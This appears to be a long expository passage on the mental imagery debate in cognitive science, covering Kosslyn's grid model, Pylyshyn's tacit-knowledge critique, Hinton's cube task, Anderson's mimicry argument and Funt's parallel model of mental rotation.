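To form an image of a chair, the program reads the list of points for the chair's basic shape and fills the matching cells. Its stored facts include that the cushion goes on the seat, so it then searches the grid for a seat. If it finds one, it calculates how large the cushion should be and fills the cushion's cells too. If the image is too small for the tests to pick out a seat, the program leaves the cushion out. Small images should therefore be quick to form but hard to examine, which is what Kosslyn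 had found in people.

To check whether the chair has arms, the program looks up how large arms are and adjusts the image until the dots are dense enough to show arms of that size. It enlarges a pattern by moving the dots outwards, starting with the outermost, and rotates it by shifting the dots around a pivot. It scans by sliding the pattern across the grid until a different part lies at the centre, where the image is sharpest.

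All these operations proceed in small steps, so a larger change takes longer. Kosslyn and colleagues' reasons for this design are that the program can check after each step whether it has gone far enough, and that small distortions are easier to repair than large ones. But the program can also erase an image and redraw it from the stored list, doubling its size by doubling each point's distance, or turning it by 40° by adding 40° to each point's angle. Such a "blink" takes the same time however large the change. People told to change an image's size this way were generally slower than when they changed it gradually. With scanning, blinks were faster than gradual shifts beyond a certain distance. The model therefore predicts that times rise with distance only if we assume that people choose the gradual method.

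### Scanning an imagined map

If an image preserves distances, moving attention further across it should take longer. In 1973, Kosslyn asked people to focus on one place on an imagined object and then look for another part, and they took longer when that part was further away. But the more distant parts also had more parts in between. A network of statements that links each part to its neighbours would give the same result, because reaching a distant part requires crossing more links.

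In 1978, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser separated the effect of distance from the effect of the number of items scanned. In one experiment, people scanned three different distances across a mental image, with zero, one or two letters along the way. Their scanning times rose with the distance and, independently, with the number of letters.

In the best-known experiment, people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a tree and a rock. The 21 distances between pairs of objects all differed by at least half a centimetre. People then imagined the map and focused on an object that the experimenter named. When they heard a second word, they looked for that object on the imagined map, scanned to it and pressed a button on arrival. In half the trials, the second word named something that was not on the map, and they pressed another button. The time people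 took to reach an object increased linearly with its distance from the object they started from.

A second group also imagined the map and focused on the first object, but only had to decide whether the second word named something on the map. They did not have to consult the image, and distance had no effect on their response times. This counts against the idea that the delay came from looking up the objects in an underlying list, since both groups had to look them up. It also shows that the effect depends on what people think their task is, which later became the main objection to the scanning results.

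People might also get from one imagined object to a nearby one faster because they store nearby objects together. To test this, the experimenters showed people drawings of faces with light or dark eyes placed 3, 4 or 5 inches above the mouth. After removing each drawing, they told people to imagine the face as large as would fit, half that size, or so large that only the mouth was in view. People focused on the mouth of the imagined face, heard "light" or "dark", and glanced up to check the eyes. They took longer when the eyes were further from the mouth and when the whole image was larger. How they had stored the face could not explain the effect of image size, because they learned the size only afterwards.

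### Small images and the edge of the image

Other experiments tested whether the medium has limited resolution. In 1975 Kosslyn asked people to imagine animals at different sizes and to press a button when they could see a named part, or see that the animal lacked it. They took longer with small images, and often said they had to "zoom in" first. One would expect this if the medium were a grid with too few cells to show a small part clearly.

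Kosslyn's experiment with pairs such as a cat's claws and its head is evidence against the idea that people using imagery only consult a list of the animal's properties. Such a list could explain why people confirm parts faster on a large image, if they call up more of the list when told to form one. But if the list starts with the properties most strongly associated with the animal, people should confirm those fastest, whatever their size. People associate claws with cats more strongly than heads, but the head is larger. They confirmed the head faster when they looked for the part on an image, and the claws faster when they answered without instructions to use imagery. The list might put large parts first whenever someone asks for an image, but nothing else about the list account suggests that it should.

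In a commentary on the 1979 article, Geoffrey Hinton offered an explanation that is harder to dismiss. Suppose people store the positions of the parts as numbers with small errors. If two parts are 10 units apart, an error of 1 unit is a tenth of the distance between them. If the image shrinks until they are 2 units apart, the same error is half the distance. People would then benefit from enlarging the image before judging how the parts are related, even without a grid. This explanation assumes only that stored quantities are slightly inaccurate, so slow responses to small images do not by themselves show that images have a depictive format.

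Kosslyn also tried to measure the extent of the medium. People imagined walking towards a distant object until the image seemed to overflow, then estimated their distance from the object at that point. They gave greater distances for larger objects. When people imagined pictures or objects they had just seen, the visual angle at overflow stayed about the same. Kosslyn estimated that an image remains entirely visible up to an angle of around 20°. At that angle, a dog 1 metre long would begin to overflow at about 2.8 metres, and a horse 2.5 metres long at about 7 metres.

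The angle was smaller when the instructions defined overflow more strictly, which suggests that images fade towards the edge rather than stopping at a sharp border. Usually only about 80 per cent of people could do the task. Timing people as they scanned the longest line they could imagine without overflow gave a similar angle, as did asking them to show the line's length with their hands. The agreement is impressive, but people's estimates of distance may also draw on what they know about how much of their view a nearby horse fills.

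### One model for many effects

Someone who thinks that images consist of statements can explain each of these results separately. They could assume that distant places on the map are more links apart, that a request for a large image activates more of a list, and that another rule limits how large things can appear. Kosslyn and colleagues object that each assumption is made only to fit one result. Their model explains all three results with a single grid that has a limited number of cells, and therefore has distances, a grain and an edge.

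They make a similar argument about rotation. The program that represents an object's tilt as a number doesn't need to increase that number step by step, because the connections between the listed parts are the same at every tilt and the program could compare them immediately. In a grid, the tilt is part of the pattern, so two patterns at different tilts will not match cell for cell until one has been rotated.

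The grid also led them to expect that larger images would rotate more slowly, because a pattern twice as wide and twice as high covers four times as many cells, and the program has to process all of those cells at every step. Shwartz confirmed in 1979 that people rotate larger images more slowly when the complexity is the same. In a description like Hinton's, size is a separate quantity that stays constant during a turn, so there is no obvious reason for it to affect the speed of rotation. Hinton could reply that the outer parts of a larger figure have further to travel, but he would then have to assume a limit on how fast their positions can change.

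The argument from a single model is weaker than it looks, however, because Kosslyn and colleagues had designed the grid around many of the results it explains. They gave it limited resolution because people were slow with small images, and they made its patterns fade because people had trouble maintaining complex images. Pylyshyn complained in his commentary that the model was ad hoc in the same sense as its rivals. Kosslyn and colleagues readily admitted that they often adjusted the model to fit the data. They proposed to judge it by whether they could keep accounting for new results without undoing earlier parts of the model.

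Two predictions from Kosslyn's account failed. Pinker and Kosslyn had expected people to scan an image of six objects more slowly than an image of four, and to move one object equally fast within either image. The group later distinguished operations that shift the whole grid from operations that must first mark off a region. The second kind takes longer in a crowded scene. This distinction fits the results and makes further predictions, but the group introduced it after seeing the data.

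Hinton's commentary also described a figure that should be easy to examine if images are patterns in a grid. It consists of two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and one upside down, with the tip of the second resting on the middle of the first one's base. People who imagine this figure often find the diamond where the triangles overlap, but tend to miss two larger parallelograms that are much easier to see in a drawing. Hinton concluded that people store the figure as two triangles, a description that does not include the parallelograms.

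Kosslyn and colleagues answered that people draw the triangles in the buffer one after the other, so one has faded more than the other by the time they look for parallelograms. A shape that combines lines from both is therefore hard to pick out. This is a fair reply, because the model already included fading. But if the same shapes can be hard to find in a grid and in a description, the two are harder to tell apart by experiment.

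Rotation in depth is a more serious problem because the grid is flat, yet Shepard and Metzler's participants mentally rotated objects in depth as quickly as in the picture plane. Kosslyn and colleagues suggested that the long-term files store depth information and that rotation in depth takes place there. If so, the grid does not explain why response time rises linearly with the angle of rotation in depth, and the theory must also explain why two different mechanisms run at the same speed.

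### Functional space

Kosslyn allowed that the medium might be a flat sheet of brain tissue, but his theory required only a "functional space", a set of locations that the mind's operations treat as near or far from one another. His example was an array in a computer. A program can store a 100-by-100 grid as a single line of 10,000 memory cells, one row after another. The cell to the right of a given cell is then the next one in the line, while the cell below it is 100 places further on and is a neighbour only because the instruction for moving down adds 100. If every operation follows such instructions, the program can scan and rotate patterns as though the cells formed a square.

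Pylyshyn objects that the grid's spatial properties come entirely from the program's instructions. Nothing about the memory prevents a program from jumping from the first cell to the last, or from treating the cell 37 places on as the one below. A theorist could give a list of names the same order with a rule that anyone going from "hut" to "rock" must pass through every name between them. Pylyshyn admits that this rule would be ad hoc, but no more so than the rules for the grid.

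On a real surface, a longer path takes longer to cross at a given speed. Pylyshyn therefore thinks Kosslyn has to choose between a real surface and a functional one. If the grid stands for a real surface in the brain, the theory explains the scanning times but requires visual cortex or some other area to provide such a surface. If the grid is only functional, a theorist can give it any property the data require, so it explains nothing. In Palmer's terms, the functional grid's constraints are extrinsic, so it is relation-preserving at most.

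Kosslyn and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection in 1979. They said that it would count against any theory that began with a physical model. Niels Bohr compared the atom to a solar system, and it would be absurd to reject his theory because an atom contains no real planets. The comparison only partly helps them, because Bohr could explain what holds an electron near the nucleus by electrical attraction, without relying on the planets. Kosslyn needs a similar explanation of why people should pass through the places in between when no surface forces them to. Small steps would be useful for checking and repairing the image, but the blink shows that even his own program can do without them.

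Their other replies are stronger. They argued that a structure may be spatial at one level even if the routines beneath it are not, and that the spatial level may be the one that explains rotation. They also suggested that vision uses the same buffer, which limits the properties they can attribute to it. For example, they predicted that nobody can make the buffer four-dimensional at will. Pylyshyn replied that people may be unable to imagine a four-dimensional block simply because they do not know what one would look like.

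A functional space could still explain the times if its operations had the same restrictions in every task, whatever a person believed or wanted. The operations would then in effect be part of the medium, and the medium would be structure-preserving. For example, no pattern in the grid could put the hut 2 cm from the tree, the tree 3 cm from the rock and the hut 9 cm from the rock. But if people can choose to cross an imagined island slowly, quickly or in a single jump, the restrictions come from what they are trying to imagine.

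## Pylyshyn's view that the data show what people know about the imagined scene

A pattern in behaviour that comes from what someone is representing can look just like one that comes from their cognitive machinery. Pylyshyn illustrates this with a box of unknown construction that emits long and short pulses. A long enough recording shows that a pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except when two long-short pairs come first. This pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e, except after c", because the box is sending English words in Morse code, where two short pulses stand for I, one for E, and long-short-long-short for C. An engineer who opened the box would find no circuit responsible for the pattern.

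If the box sent text in another language, the regularity could change while the wiring stayed the same. Other regularities do come from the wiring. The box uses only two lengths of pulse, for example, and would do so in any language. The engineer could not work out which regularities come from the wiring using recordings of English alone, however long they were. Pylyshyn believes that most of the core experiments on imagery recorded something like the spelling rule. On his view, people take longer to scan across a larger imagined distance because they know that it would take longer on a real map.

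### Architecture and tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn calls the fixed properties of a mind its cognitive architecture. By definition, learning a fact, drawing an inference or forming a wish does not directly change it. Beliefs can change it only indirectly, for example by leading someone to take a drug or repeat an exercise for months, which may then alter the architecture. He contrasts the architecture with tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows about how things look and behave and uses without stating it.

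One of Pylyshyn's examples is a yellow filter that partly overlaps a blue one. When asked what colour the overlap would be, many people imagine the filters and look. According to Pylyshyn, Kosslyn argued in 1981 that a property of imagery determines the colour they see. Pylyshyn objects that people can imagine the overlap in any colour they like, so the format of the image cannot determine it. He concludes that the colour depends on what people know or remember about filters. Real filters of these colours let green light through, and people who do not know how filters combine generally get the answer wrong.

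Some people report one colour when they imagine the filters and another when they answer without an image. This looks like a problem for Pylyshyn, since they have the same knowledge both times. He replies that the way a question is asked affects which knowledge people use, whether or not they form an image. If people imagine someone writing "759 + 356 =" on a blackboard and then have to say which number comes next, some will do the sum and others will guess. The reply is plausible, but it makes his account harder to test, because nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a person will use.

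### What the penetrability test can show

Pylyshyn's test is to change what people believe or want, and see whether the effect changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal. If it does, the effect is cognitively penetrable, and the architecture does not explain it. People who learn how yellow and blue filters combine, for example, should start to see green where the imagined filters overlap.

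Some visual effects do persist whatever the viewer believes. In a commentary on Pylyshyn's 2002 article, Zaidi and Griffiths describe an apartment building in New York whose balconies seem to tilt upwards from one side and downwards from the other. The balconies are level, but knowing this never weakens the illusion. Pylyshyn has used the same test, independence from belief, to identify the early stages of vision.

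However, an effect that persists after experimenters try to change people's beliefs need not come from the architecture of imagery. People do not give up every belief when told it is false, so the effect may depend on a belief that the experimenters failed to change. The effect may also come from another system, such as vision. People who watch a moving object and then recall where it was last tend to place it too far forward. Freyd and Finke attributed this to the architecture of imagery, but Pylyshyn suspects that part of it is visual, because people see moving objects slightly ahead of where they are.

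In another commentary on the article, Arterberry, Craver-Lemley and Reeves describe an effect that seems to pass the test. People had to detect a small offset between real vertical lines. They did worse when they imagined other lines in the same place, even horizontal ones, although real horizontal lines did not interfere. If people had been simulating what they knew about seeing, imagined horizontal lines would not have interfered either. In one study, the experimenters told half the participants that imagining vertical lines would help and the other half that it would hurt, and both groups did worse. So imagining can affect vision in ways that people neither expect nor choose, although this does not show what format the image has.

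If the effect does change with beliefs or goals, a fixed mechanism may still be at work, with knowledge only directing it. Someone who wants to see what is behind a tree moves their head, and what they see changes, but this doesn't show that the eye lacks fixed optics. Similarly, suppose that people have an inner surface, and that their attention can cross it at any speed up to some limit. At 10 cm per second, attention takes 0.2 seconds to travel between two places 2 cm apart on an imagined map, and 1.8 seconds between two places 18 cm apart. If the experimenter asks people to hurry and they double their speed, the times fall to 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. The relation between time and distance has changed with people's goals, so it is penetrable, but the longer journey still takes nine times as long because of the surface.

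In the summary of a 1981 paper, Pylyshyn claims that beliefs, goals and tacit knowledge must explain penetrable functions "at least in part", which leaves room for a mechanism to explain the rest. By 2002, he also argued that such a mechanism would be redundant. If people believed that it takes longer to shift their gaze between places on opposite banks of a river, they would take longer to do so on an imagined map. Once their beliefs account for the times, he argues, a spatial display adds nothing to the explanation.

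This argument from economy works only if beliefs account for the whole pattern. They could not explain a limit that stayed the same whatever people believed. Shepard and Metzler's participants said they could not mentally rotate an object faster than a certain speed, which could be such a limit. But it could just as well be a limit on reasoning in general. A fixed limit would show that some part of the architecture matters, but showing that this part is a spatial medium would take further evidence.

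### Imagining as simulation

According to Pylyshyn, people in most imagery tasks take the instruction to imagine an event as a request to recreate what it would be like to see it. In the map experiment, a person might recall that the hut is far from the rock, estimate how long it would take to look from one to the other, and press the button when that much time had passed. They need not do any of this deliberately. Their response times would rise with distance even if they remembered the map as a list of statements.

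Pylyshyn compares this to imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If someone finished in ten seconds, we would say they had not done what we asked, since a real performance takes about a minute. We would not conclude from a successful attempt that some inner medium takes a minute to play a waltz.

Pylyshyn explains people's slowness with small images in a similar way. A real mouse seen from far away shows less detail, so anyone who imagines a small mouse realistically will leave details out. He knew of no experiment that compared a large, blurry image with a small, sharp one, but he thinks people would have to be faster with the small, sharp image, because a sharp view shows more than a blurred one. Anyone who answered otherwise would have misunderstood the instructions. If people were faster with the small, sharp image, the grain of the medium could not be the whole explanation for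 the usual result.

Pylyshyn's account requires only that people know roughly what it is like to look from one place to another. Critics have often misjudged this requirement. Denis and Carfantan asked people to predict the results of imagery experiments, including scanning, and found that they often failed. Pylyshyn replies that this tests people's theories of psychology. His account also does not require people to guess what the experimenter hopes to find, so ruling out experimental demand would not rule out tacit knowledge.

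The account can explain opposite results, though. If a result matches real seeing, Pylyshyn can say that people knew how seeing works, and if it doesn't, he can say that they lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the task. His point about the mouse also applies to his own account, because an experiment that could only have come out one way is as poor evidence for tacit knowledge as it is for a pictorial medium. The account makes a riskier prediction when experimenters change people's beliefs or their reasons for simulating a movement, as several scanning experiments have tried to do.

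Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) object that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation of imagery, if it is an explanation at all. They also suggest that the knowledge itself might have a depictive format. Pylyshyn accepts that his account does not cover everything, but answers that these experiments do not even rule out the knowledge being stored in protein molecules. That is fair, but by the same reasoning the scanning times do not favour a propositional format over a depictive one.

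Mental paper folding is one case that knowledge of appearances does not explain. Shepard and Feng showed people flat patterns of squares and asked whether two arrows would meet if the pattern were folded up. People took longer when the answer required more folds. Pylyshyn compares this to naming the fourth letter after M. Most people have to go through N, O and P to reach Q, because they learned the alphabet as a sequence. Similarly, people know what one fold does, so they have to apply that knowledge once for each fold. On this view, the times are evidence of how people have organised their knowledge, not of a fact about paper or a pictorial format.

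Pylyshyn gives a different explanation for rotation. He suggests there may be good computational reasons to turn a shape a little at a time, such as limited working memory, which would apply whatever the format of the representation. He cites as an example a mechanism that Marr and Nishihara proposed in 1976. The mechanism would take a structured description of the object as input, turn one simple corner at a time, and work out how that corner looked from the new angle.

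The spatial effects may sometimes come from real space. Many participants keep their eyes open, and someone who imagines the island on a wall can think of the church as at a particular speck and the beach as at a corner. Their attention then has to cross the real distance between the two. Pylyshyn suggests that this might even work briefly with closed eyes, because people remember where things are around them. The relations among the imagined places would then obey geometry because each place is tied to a real location on the wall.

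### The null hypothesis and its history

Pylyshyn's "null hypothesis" is that imagery uses the same format and processes as other reasoning, and differs only in its content, which includes how things look. He assumes this common format consists of symbols that combine into larger structures, much as words combine into sentences. The meaning of such a structure depends on its parts in a way theorists understand, and he thinks any system capable of general reasoning needs this property. Anyone who proposes a different format for images also has to explain how the results of imagery get from that format into reasoning.

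Pylyshyn admits that he does not believe "in my heart of hearts" the null hypothesis that imagery is no different from other reasoning. He thinks imagery probably differs in some way, but that nobody has said how. He uses the hypothesis to show what a better theory would have to explain. He also concedes that discrete symbols have no generally satisfactory way to represent continuous quantities, and that the mind might need an analog system for many purposes. This is quite a large concession, because distances and angles are continuous quantities.

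Pylyshyn's position had changed over three decades. It began with *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain* (1973), a critique of mental imagery. Hinton summarises the paper's positive claim as the view that images resemble structural descriptions, the networks of relations that researchers had used to represent sentences and propositions. That claim concerns the format of images. In 1981, Pylyshyn argued instead that tacit knowledge was a more plausible explanation of the data than an analog medium.

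That summary described both scanning and rotation as penetrable. In 2002, however, Pylyshyn called rotation robust and "probably not cognitively penetrable", and explained it by the demands of the computation. The change matters because rotation had started the debate. He later argued only that rotation does not reveal the format, but still argued that the scanning effect comes from what people know.

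### The cube on its corner

None of this is positive evidence that images consist of descriptions. The best such evidence comes from Hinton's cube task, which nearly everyone he asked got wrong. He asked people to imagine a wire cube on a table with one face towards them, and to pick out the bottom front left corner and the diagonally opposite one, at the top back right. They then had to imagine tipping the cube until it stood on the first corner with the second directly above. Finally, they had to hold a fingertip about a foot above the table to mark the top corner, and point to the remaining corners with their other hand.

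We can work out where the other corners are by giving each corner a three-digit label. The first digit is 1 if the corner was on the right before the cube tipped, the second is 1 if it was at the back, and the third is 1 if it was at the top. The cube now stands on 000, with 111 above it. All the edges slope equally, so each 1 in a label adds a third of the total height. The corners 100, 010 and 001 are therefore one third of the way up, and 110, 101 and 011 are two thirds of the way up. Edges join corners whose labels differ in one digit, so these six corners form a ring that alternates between the two heights, running 100, 110, 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100.

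The labels are also a description, and they make the task easy, so the difficulty doesn't come from using descriptions in general. On Hinton's account, it depends on which relations a description makes explicit. The usual description of a cube has a square at the top, a square at the bottom and four upright edges. But one can also see the tipped cube as an upright tripod at the top and an upside-down one at the bottom, joined by the zigzag ring.

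Each description makes some facts about the cube easy to see and others hard. Hinton suggests painting the six edges of the ring in one colour and the other six in another. The colours look orderly to someone who sees tripods and a ring, but jumbled to someone who sees an ordinary cube. People who knew the tripod description often thought that the edges of the top tripod were steeper than those of the ring, although each edge of the tripod is parallel to two edges of the ring.

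A few people found a way to do the original task by imagining the cube as two level diamonds, one above the other, and tipping the whole thing backwards. Some could then point to all six corners in roughly the right places, yet they could not see that the corners formed a zigzag ring. This is Hinton's most telling observation, because if they had been inspecting a picture, the ring would have been in it.

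A defender of images could answer that twelve edges are too many to maintain at once. Hinton's findings give this some support, since people did markedly better when they had to turn only three connected edges of the cube, though some still failed. Hinton presented the tasks informally and described them as demonstrations.

Later experiments with simpler figures support the same conclusion. Pylyshyn describes work by Slezak, who had people memorise shapes that look like something else after a quarter turn. None of them could recognise the second object by turning the image in their minds, but they could draw the original shape from memory and recognised the object once they turned the drawing. Peterson's participants did better with figures such as one that looks like either a snail or an elephant. Between 30 and 65 per cent of them reinterpreted some parts of their image, although the number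 fell by half when she counted only the interpretations that people reach when looking at the real figure. People can evidently reinterpret mental images sometimes, but much less easily than drawings.

Hinton's conclusion is weaker than the null hypothesis. He argued that descriptions are an essential part of images, but allowed that images might also contain a representation of how the object looks from one viewpoint. He also suggested that the brain might handle the angles in a description as an analog computer does, with feedback that forces each value to change gradually. Such a description could not jump from a tilt of 40° to one of 100°, so it would be structure-preserving with respect to tilt without being depictive.

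### Whether second-order isomorphism rescues depiction

In *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations*, Amiri and Marsolek (2002) look for another middle position. They take Pylyshyn to require that distances in the brain stand for distances in the imagined scene. They propose that the parts of the visual system that recognise shapes have only a second-order isomorphism, in which similar views of objects have similar representations. Their model comes from Edelman, who described how a series of transformations could turn each view into a point in an abstract space with fewer dimensions while keeping nearby views close together. The points represent how alike the shapes are but not the geometry of any one shape.

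On this proposal, people perform a mental rotation by moving smoothly through the space from one view to another. Amiri and Marsolek compare the movement to a neural network passing through a series of similar states before it settles. The space is part of the architecture because people also use it to recognise things and could not rearrange it without impairing their recognition. Amiri and Marsolek call such representations "pseudo-depictive".

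Pylyshyn answered that a second-order isomorphism is compatible with any format, including statements, so it reveals nothing about the format unless we know why it holds. He called the suggestion that the architecture is responsible "interesting and substantive", but thought it unlikely for similarity judgements in general, because people change them by attending to different features.

Pylyshyn seems to be right that the isomorphism only preserves relations. The assumption that the system has to pass through the points in between might add something. If the system cannot skip those points, the medium enforces the order of the views and preserves their structure. But that assumption comes from the comparison with a network that settles gradually, and the isomorphism does not guarantee it.

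Even then the result would support Shepard rather than Kosslyn. No part of a point in this space stands for a part of the object, and the space contains no distance between the hut and the rock. To explain scanning, Amiri and Marsolek would have to treat the maps centred on the hut and on the rock as two views, and show that the views become steadily less alike as the distance grows.

Their account of rotation may also make a different prediction from Shepard's for shapes that look almost the same upside down, such as a letter N with a small nick in one corner. The points for the upright and inverted views should be close together, so the route between them could be short and a 180° comparison could be one of the quickest. On Shepard's account, people turn the shape through every orientation in between, so 180° should take the longest.

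## Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot decide between formats

Kosslyn and Pylyshyn disagreed about what response times reveal, but both expected experiments to help settle whether images have a spatial format. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments cannot settle it. He claimed that for any theory in which people use mental pictures, someone can construct a theory in which they use abstract statements that predicts the same responses at the same times, and vice versa. Anderson had helped to develop HAM and other propositional models of memory, so his argument counted against his own side as well as Kosslyn's.

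Anderson began with the arguments each side had already made. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had dismissed as ad hoc the idea that people call up fewer propositions about an object when told to imagine it small. Anderson replied that the fixed grain of Kosslyn's medium is also an added assumption, because a small picture could just as well have a finer grain than a large one.

The arguments against pictures also failed. Pylyshyn had noted that people who forget part of a scene tend to lose a meaningful part rather than an arbitrary region, as one would expect from a damaged photograph. Anderson answered with a deliberately crude model in which someone remembers a chess position as several overlapping dot pictures, connected by phrases such as "knight attacks king". If each picture shows a meaningful group of pieces, forgetting one removes a meaningful part of the position.

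Anderson also gave up an argument he had made with Bower, that people need an abstract code to translate between mental pictures and words. If translating between two codes always required a third, translating from pictures into the third code would require a fourth, and so on without end. He concluded that in each of these disputes the evidence concerned a process, and that nobody had shown that only one format could support it.

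### The mimicry result

Anderson describes a model of the mind as a set I of possible internal states and three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal state; transformation, T, turns one internal state into another; and decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response. A single state may represent several things, such as a letter in memory and a letter on a screen, so T can combine them as well as alter one of them.

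Now take a second format with its own set of states, I*. A function f pairs each state in I with a state in I*, much as someone might pair each picture with a full description of it. Anderson requires f to be one-to-one, so that no two pictures share a description, and to have an inverse, f⁻¹, that a machine could compute. He also requires each stimulus to receive the corresponding code in both models, so that E*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus S. Two operations on the new format then reproduce every response of the original model:

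T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹

D* = D∘f⁻¹

These formulas read from right to left. To carry out T*, the second model translates its state back into the old format, applies the old transformation, and translates the result into the new format.

The proof is short. Suppose the original model starts in the state i₀ = E(S) and passes through i₁ = T(i₀), i₂ = T(i₁) and so on. The second model starts in f(i₀). Whenever it is in f(iₖ), its next state is

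T*(f(iₖ)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(iₖ)))) = f(T(iₖ)) = f(iₖ₊₁),

so it goes through the translations of the original's states in the same order. If the original responds after n steps, its response is D(iₙ). The second model's response is D*(f(iₙ)) = D(f⁻¹(f(iₙ))) = D(iₙ), which is the same.

Each condition rules out some cases. For example, a translation from drawn lines to tables of statements would not be one-to-one, because sticks of 10, 20 and 40 cm have the same table as sticks of 10, 20 and 30 cm. A model that has only the table therefore cannot mimic one that uses the lines to decide whether the longest stick is twice as long as the next.

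Without a computable inverse, nobody could specify the process T*. Anderson thinks this condition is easy to meet. It holds if both encodings are primitive recursive, which roughly means that one can set a limit in advance on how long the computation will take. A theorist can then build f by running E backwards to recover a stimulus and applying E* to it. Anderson finds it hard to imagine that the brain computes anything outside this class.

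The requirement of corresponding codes stops a theorist from assigning codes to stimuli at will. The claim that memory uses logical formulas predicts almost nothing until we know which formula encodes which event. The formula give(John, Mary, ball) could be someone's code for "Fred eats pizza". Anderson therefore treats the encoding as part of a theory of representation.

These conditions still allow many models to mimic one another. Anderson takes it as agreed that propositions can express all the information in a picture, so a propositional model can mimic a pictorial one. Even a model that simply stores a copy of each stimulus could mimic any model whose encoding is reversible.

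The result applies to the difference between relation-preserving and structure-preserving representations. Statements about length can form a circle that no drawn lines could, but a table-based mimic of the lines never produces one, because every table it writes is the translation of a possible drawing. T* therefore excludes circles even though the tables have no rule against them. Behaviour will be the same whether the medium enforces a structure or a process maintains that structure in a more permissive medium. Some people felt that when the operations of two models correspond this closely, the distinction between them becomes almost meaningless, and Anderson agreed.

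### Two ways to turn a letter

Anderson's worked example is Cooper and Shepard's task, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or backward. In his image model, an R is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which squares the letter fills. T repeatedly turns the whole pattern through a small angle around its centre until certain features show that the letter is upright. D then compares the pattern with a stored upright R, and the model outputs "normal" if the filled squares match closely enough.

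In the propositional model, a set of statements divides the R into five straight lines and a half-circle. The statements give the length of each piece, the angles between the straight lines, and the directions of five points on the letter as seen from a sixth point, halfway down the stem. Here are Anderson's values for an upright R, measured anticlockwise from a horizontal line pointing right, followed by values one can work out for an R turned by 10° and for a backward R.

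| Point on the letter | Upright R | R turned by 10° | Upright backward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90° | 100° | 90° |
| Top of the curve | 63° | 73° | 117° |
| Bottom of the curve | 0° | 10° | 180° |
| Foot of the stem | 270° | 280° | 270° |
| Foot of the leg | 315° | 325° | 225° |

A backward R has the same line lengths and the same angles between lines as a normal one, so only these five directions distinguish them. If an R starts 120° from upright and each step turns it by 10°, both models take 12 steps, pass through the same orientations and give the same answer.

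The example also shows that T* can be much simpler than its formula suggests. In the image model, encoding changes nothing because the stimulus is already a grid, so f is the process that parses a grid into lines and curves. Under the literal formula, T* would draw the R from its description, turn the drawing and parse it again at every step. This changes only the five directions, so T* can simply add 10° to each.

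This shortcut matches an ideal grid better than a real one. When a program turns a pattern of filled squares by 10°, the squares no longer line up with the cells, so it has to move each square to the nearest cell, which makes the letter's edges ragged. Twelve such steps could visibly damage the letter, but adding 10° to a stored angle twelve times would not. If this damage were why people made more errors after larger turns, an exact mimic would have to degrade its angle values to the same degree. Anderson grants that a task with very similar figures would require careful matching of the two models' measures of similarity. A normal R and a backward one are different enough that such matching hardly matters here.

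Kosslyn and Pomerantz had argued that turning a figure by 180° should be especially easy for a propositional system, because it could reverse every relation, so that "right" became "left". A turn of 45° would require more complicated substitutions. Yet people take longer to turn a figure by 180° than by 45°. Anderson asked in response why a picture should turn gradually. A program like Kosslyn's could compute a 180° turn in as many processor cycles as a much smaller turn. Both theories need the extra assumption that the turn proceeds in small steps, and he thought it equally arbitrary in each.

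The argument from 180° also works only against descriptions that use words such as "left" and "above". If the description uses numerical angles, adding 180 is no easier than adding 45. Kosslyn's group later argued that rotation proceeds in small steps because small distortions are easier to repair, but exact angle values do not become distorted, so a propositional theorist would need a different reason for taking small steps.

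### Whether the mimic can keep time

The proof shows that the two models take the same number of steps. For their response times to match, each step must also take as long as its counterpart in the other model. A mimic that carries out T* literally has to apply f⁻¹, T and f in the time the original model takes to apply T alone.

Anderson proposed assuming that the mimic's operations are fast enough, which nobody in 1978 knew enough about the brain to rule out. He also thought the assumption was rarely necessary because a theorist can usually find a shortcut like the one for the letter R, although the theorem does not guarantee one.

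The speed a mimic needs to match the image model's timing depends on how many lines the figure has. Suppose the image model turns any figure by one step in 10 milliseconds, because it moves all the filled cells at once. A mimic takes 1 millisecond to make the same turn, plus half a millisecond for each line it has to draw and parse, so it can keep up for figures of up to 18 lines. Doubling the speed of all its operations raises the limit to 38 lines. No fixed speed is enough for every possible figure, but a theorist only has to cover the figures on which experimenters can test people.

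The mimic must also avoid finishing early. The image model takes 10 milliseconds per step for every figure, so the mimic would have to wait 6 milliseconds at each step for a figure of six lines and 3 milliseconds for a figure of twelve. These waits would have no purpose except to match the image model's timing. A psychologist could not detect them from response times, but would have good reason to prefer the model that doesn't need them.

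Anderson's assumption that the speeds can be adjusted is harmless for a single task, but it becomes harder to maintain with each additional task that the model has to explain using the same operations. At the average speed of Cooper's participants, a step of 30°, the largest consistent with her results, lasts about 52 milliseconds. A mimic that draws and parses the shape at every step has to do both within that time. If separate experiments showed that people need longer to parse a drawing of such a shape, the theorist would have to suppose that parsing speeds up during rotation.

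### Gradual rotation without an analog medium

Anderson's propositional model turns a letter gradually because he stipulated that it should. *A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (Funt, 1983) describes a program whose gradual rotation follows from the connections between its parts. The program takes two line drawings like those of Shepard and Metzler, works out the three-dimensional shape of each object, and divides the information about each shape among many small processors.

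The processors are like dots spread evenly over a hollow sphere with the object inside. A narrow cone runs from each processor to the centre of the sphere, and the processor stores how far from the centre the object's surface crosses that cone. Funt's simulation had 482 cones. Twelve processors exchange messages with five neighbours, and the rest with six.

To turn the object, each processor calculates where its piece of the surface will be after a small rotation. If the new position is in a neighbour's area, the processor sends its stored distances to that neighbour. Information can move only one neighbour per step, so a 120° turn takes twice as many steps as a 60° turn. If someone stopped the program partway, the processors would hold the object at an intermediate orientation. When the two objects line up, the processors work in parallel, each comparing its own distances for the two objects.

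Funt has a practical reason for connecting only neighbouring processors, besides the fit of the resulting small steps with Shepard's data. Connecting every pair of 482 processors would take 115,921 links, while connecting only neighbours takes 1,440. Any brain or computer that spreads a task over many units faces a similar limit on its wiring.

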